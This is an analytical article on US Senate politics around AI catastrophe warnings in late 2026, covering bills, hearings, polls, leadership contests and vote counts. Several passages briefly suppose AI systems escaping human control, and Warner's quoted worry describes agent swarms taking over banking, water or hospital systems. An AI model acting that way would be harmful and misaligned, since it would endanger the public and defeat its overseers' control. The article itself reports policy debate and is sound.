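From September 1 to December 4, 2026, senators proposed bills to guard against an AI catastrophe at nearly eight times the 2023–2025 rate. No committee is known to have approved any of these bills, the full Senate has not voted on any, and none has become law. So far, the warnings have affected Senate discussion much more than AI companies' legal obligations.

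### Before and after

The table counts the same kinds of events as the earlier tally for 2023 to 2025. It leaves out bills on subjects such as copyright, deepfakes and chip exports.

| | 2023 to 2025 (36 months) | September 1 to December 4, 2026 (3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings and group briefings on catastrophic risk | At least 4 | At least 2 |
| Bills | At least 6 | At least 4 |
| Bills with sponsors from both parties | At least 5 | At least 1 |
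| Committee approvals | At least 2 | None reported |
| Requests to pass a bill by unanimous consent | At least 1, blocked | 2, both blocked |
| Votes of the full Senate on these bills | 0 | 0 |
| Laws requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophe | 0 | 0 |

Since September 2026, Josh Hawley has held a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Bernie Sanders has held a private briefing. Senators have also proposed four bills: John Kennedy's for a kill switch, Mark Warner's for a safety board, Sanders's for a ban, and one on liability from Hawley and Chris Murphy.

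The lack of committee approvals means little so far. Committees approved two such bills in the previous three years, so three months without one is normal, especially when senators spent much of that time campaigning.

The drop in bipartisan sponsorship is more surprising, because news coverage in September was about the parties coming together. Only one of the four bills, from Hawley and Murphy, has sponsors from both parties. Warner's two partners are both Democrats, according to PYMNTS, and press accounts name no Senate cosponsor for Kennedy or Sanders. Haste may explain some of this, since a senator who writes a bill in a week has little time to find a partner. The number of bipartisan bills would rise if John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced their draft.

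The events of September 2026 do not account for all the new activity in Congress. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that by September 14, members of both chambers had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Sanders had announced his ban before Jacob Coxon resigned. Talk of extinction also began earlier. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April roundtable at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican in the House, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction."

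The September warnings had some effect. Kennedy said in mid-September that AI was "becoming an issue, particularly in the last few days," according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Thune said he spoke with Klobuchar about their bill on the night Dario Amodei published his essay. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen and tell Congress what went wrong.

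### Schumer's briefing

Chuck Schumer's first response, on September 14, was to call for senior administration officials to tell all senators in a classified session what they were doing about AI (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026). "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times.

News coverage through early December does not report that the briefing took place. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still pressing for answers about how the administration tests new models. The administration could have briefed senators quietly, but news of a meeting for all 100 of them usually gets out.

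As minority leader, Schumer could only ask for test results. From January, Democrats will have majorities on the committees and can vote to subpoena them, although administrations often fight such demands.

### More than one "holy heck moment"

Warner said that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment." He had already used the phrase five months earlier, in April, about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026). Congress still passed nothing after the July break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so a shock may be necessary for it to act but has not been enough.

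AP compared the AI debate with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when Republican presidents and Democrats in Congress acted quickly together. In both crises, voters were already losing savings, jobs or relatives, and the president wanted Congress to act. The Hugging Face break-in did little visible damage, and Trump denied that there was a danger. If the comparison is right, Congress may not act until AI has hurt many people.

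In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Warner called talk of human extinction "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to pass basic safety standards by the end of the year. He had reviewed the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft and complained that much of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they happened. His complaint suggests the draft included a duty to report incidents, which the more detailed press accounts of its terms left out.

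### What held the bills up

Senators blamed a lack of time, which was a reasonable explanation in September. When Congress returned on September 14, the House had only four working days before the campaign, and the Senate left about two weeks later.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on November 9, after the election, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill connected with AI, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centers create. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others had introduced it in September, so it reached the floor within about two months. The Warner and Kennedy bills about AI escaping control, introduced the same month, had not reached the floor in that time. The comparison isn't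 exact, because the permitting bill has backers who care little about AI, but it shows that a shortage of time was not the only obstacle.

Trump's opposition made a vote politically risky for Republicans. He also gave them an alternative to legislation, a voluntary accord with the AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson had wanted Trump to call in the heads of the companies instead of having Congress rush to legislate. Trump did so on September 29, and the companies signed the accord.

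Rivalry between committees is harder to prove. Cruz objected to Warner's bill while his own negotiations were stalled, which looks like an attempt to protect his committee's jurisdiction. But his stated reason, that the bill gave officials too much power, fits his record on regulation. The sponsors of the competing bills also disagree about policy, including who should run the tests.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought Congress already had enough support to pass several AI bills and called the delay "very much a leadership issue." If he is right, Democratic leaders in the new Congress should be able to get a safety bill through a committee and the House in the first months of 2027. If the bills stall under Maria Cantwell as they did under Cruz, disagreement over their contents will look like a larger problem than leadership.

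### What the polls measured

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

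The public was already worried before that month's warnings, so the warnings alone probably don't explain the 64%. In a poll on May 9 to 11, before the Hugging Face break-in, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. The two polls used different methods and wording, so the lower September figure doesn't show that worry fell, but it does make a large September surge unlikely.

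Support for regulation was also high before the warnings. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In an earlier Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

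Public worry about AI was already widespread before September, but it had not been enough to produce a law. Senators can usually ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. The November exit polls offer some evidence of whether people did, but the question combined AI with data centers. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, a majority of voters said the two had strongly influenced how they voted. Crowell & Moring reports, probably from the same poll, that 56% of voters called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

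Voters angry about their electricity bills, voters afraid of extinction and voters who wanted more data centers would all have answered yes. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that local concerns accounted for a good part of the 56%. Lau and colleagues see an apparent mandate to address AI policy, which is reasonable if AI policy includes data centers, but answers to the question can't show a mandate for rules on superintelligence.

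Voters also did not clearly prefer one party's approach. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

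The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they read.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that alarm distracts the public. It is weaker evidence about senators, who have limited floor time and may have to choose between a bill on deepfakes and a bill on rogue agents. Participants also saw the headlines without a president calling the danger a hoax. Researchers could test the effect of Trump's reply by showing everyone the same scientist's warning, adding his reply for a randomly chosen half, and asking both groups whether they support a particular law.

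In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development, AP reported. It modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

The group is asking for more than most people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16 to 18, found that most people wanted companies to slow down, but very few wanted AI development to stop completely. The nuclear freeze movement is also a discouraging precedent, because the Senate did not endorse a freeze despite wide public support and the House's endorsement in 1983. Still, a campaign that fails to win its main demand can make politicians more willing to accept a smaller one.

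### The votes in the next Senate

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November, bringing them to 56, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). They will also have at least 259 seats in the House. The table assumes that everyone votes and that the bill is supported by every Democrat and by the independents who sit with the party.

| Goal | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
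|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Pass the bill in the Senate afterwards | 51 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

At least four Republicans who will serve in the next Senate have sponsored or negotiated a binding rule: Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz. Their votes would be just enough to end a filibuster if the whole Democratic caucus joined them, but the four want different laws. Hawley wants mandatory government testing, while Kennedy wants companies to control their own kill switches. Thune and Cruz have been negotiating a narrow law that would override some state rules. A bill that all four accepted might be too weak for Cantwell or Sanders, and supporters would need another Republican vote for each member of the Democratic caucus they lost.

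Smith and Worcester report that Schumer has named reconciliation, the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, as one way to act without Republicans. Reconciliation could probably fund more government testers, but it remains a poor fit for safety rules. The Democratic caucus also plans to discuss abolishing or reforming the filibuster. Either change would remove the need for four Republican votes, but overriding a veto would still take 11.

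Getting those 11 would take at least seven Republicans beyond the four who have worked on a binding rule, so persuading Trump to sign may be easier. Hindustan Times reported that he had said he favored kill switches. On December 1 he said of the Democrats, "they want to make deals, and we want to make deals too," though he mentioned health care, not AI (WPXI, *Schumer defeats Van Hollen to remain Senate Democratic leader*).

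Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats look for proposals that fit the White House's March framework. The framework's aims, according to AP, include protecting children, holding down electricity costs and respecting intellectual property. Democrats could agree to all of these aims and pass a substantial AI law without addressing loss of control over AI.

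### Schumer, Van Hollen and a new committee

Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen. AI was part of the contest but did not decide it. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* lists limits on AI and data centers among Van Hollen's priorities, along with reversing cuts to food aid and Medicaid. Much of the opposition to Schumer went back to a 2025 government funding vote, so the result was not a vote against strict AI rules.

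One senator, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, used the race to press both candidates on AI, withholding his endorsement and asking them for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation." In his November 19 letter, Hickenlooper (2026) proposed outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also wanted Democrats to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would go well beyond the disclosure and audit rules in Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

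Schumer's spokeswoman said Democrats would make AI a top priority and were working on "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Schumer had similar ambitions in 2023, which led to a roadmap. A comprehensive bill also gives more senators something to object to than a short one does. But Brian Schatz, who will help Schumer count votes as the new whip, is a sponsor of Warner's safety bill and has an interest in promoting it.

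Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI, as other Democrats already had. Ruben Gallego asked for one on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked for one on September 24. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján cited the July break-ins and researchers' warnings. He wanted the warnings examined seriously, but said Congress should not assume that every prediction would come true.

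Luján mainly argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane." A model that can hack a bank and help design a virus concerns at least three committees, and it's possible that none has enough staff who understand it. A permanent group of specialists could be very useful to all of them.

The people who would lose influence are less enthusiastic. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a separate AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Schumer has not said where he stands.

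Luján's version would hold hearings and recommend policies without replacing the existing committees. That makes it easier for their chairs to accept, but they could still ignore its recommendations. It would also repeat much of what Schumer's working group did in 2023 and 2024 unless its members had a deadline or a promise of a vote. It would be better used to investigate incidents, because that work needs technical staff and doesn't have to delay any bill.

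### What could still pass by January 3

The AI measures with the best chance of passing in the lame-duck session deal with chips. Members of both parties have pushed to add export controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from using them remotely. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions, but lawmakers were still circulating versions of the text in late November.

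The chip controls have little to do with warnings about superintelligence. Their sponsors want to keep powerful chips away from a rival, and the controls would not require any American developer to test a model. But if they widened the American lead, a 45-day safety review would use up a smaller share of it, which would weaken the argument that safety rules help China.

The safety bills can still pass until the Congress ends on January 3, but by early December no news report had mentioned a markup for any of them. A sponsor could ask again for unanimous consent or try to attach a bill to the defense measure, but both routes require cooperation from people who have so far not given it.

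### Does alarm harden party lines?

Trump's language about AI risk hardened within four days. When a reporter asked him on September 10 whether he was concerned about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and two days later Trump was calling the danger a hoax and the backlash a conspiracy. The Defense Department also posted an image promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research, so the post portrayed people concerned about AI as political opponents.

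Republican voters may have moved in the same direction. In YouGov's poll from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so, a gap of about 25 points compared with five in the earlier poll. The polls' different methods could explain some of that difference, and CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI didn't closely follow party. The same pollster would have to repeat the same question to settle whether Republicans' views changed.

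Democrats have their own incentives to make AI a party issue. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that a select committee would help with "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." That gives Republicans a reason to vote against the committee even if they like the idea.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier. She credited public engagement and pressure from new state laws. Members of both parties have kept working together on narrower issues. On November 18, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the White House to speed up AI-powered cyber defenses and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the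 two senators cited recent incidents rather than forecasts of extinction.

The warnings probably helped put AI on the Senate's agenda, but they also made the subject more partisan when the argument turned to extinction or a slowdown. Warner has shown that a senator can support strict rules without making that argument. He called extinction talk over the top and then sponsored a bill that would give the government at least 45 days to examine a new model. A Republican could vote for that bill and still agree with Trump that AI will not destroy humanity.
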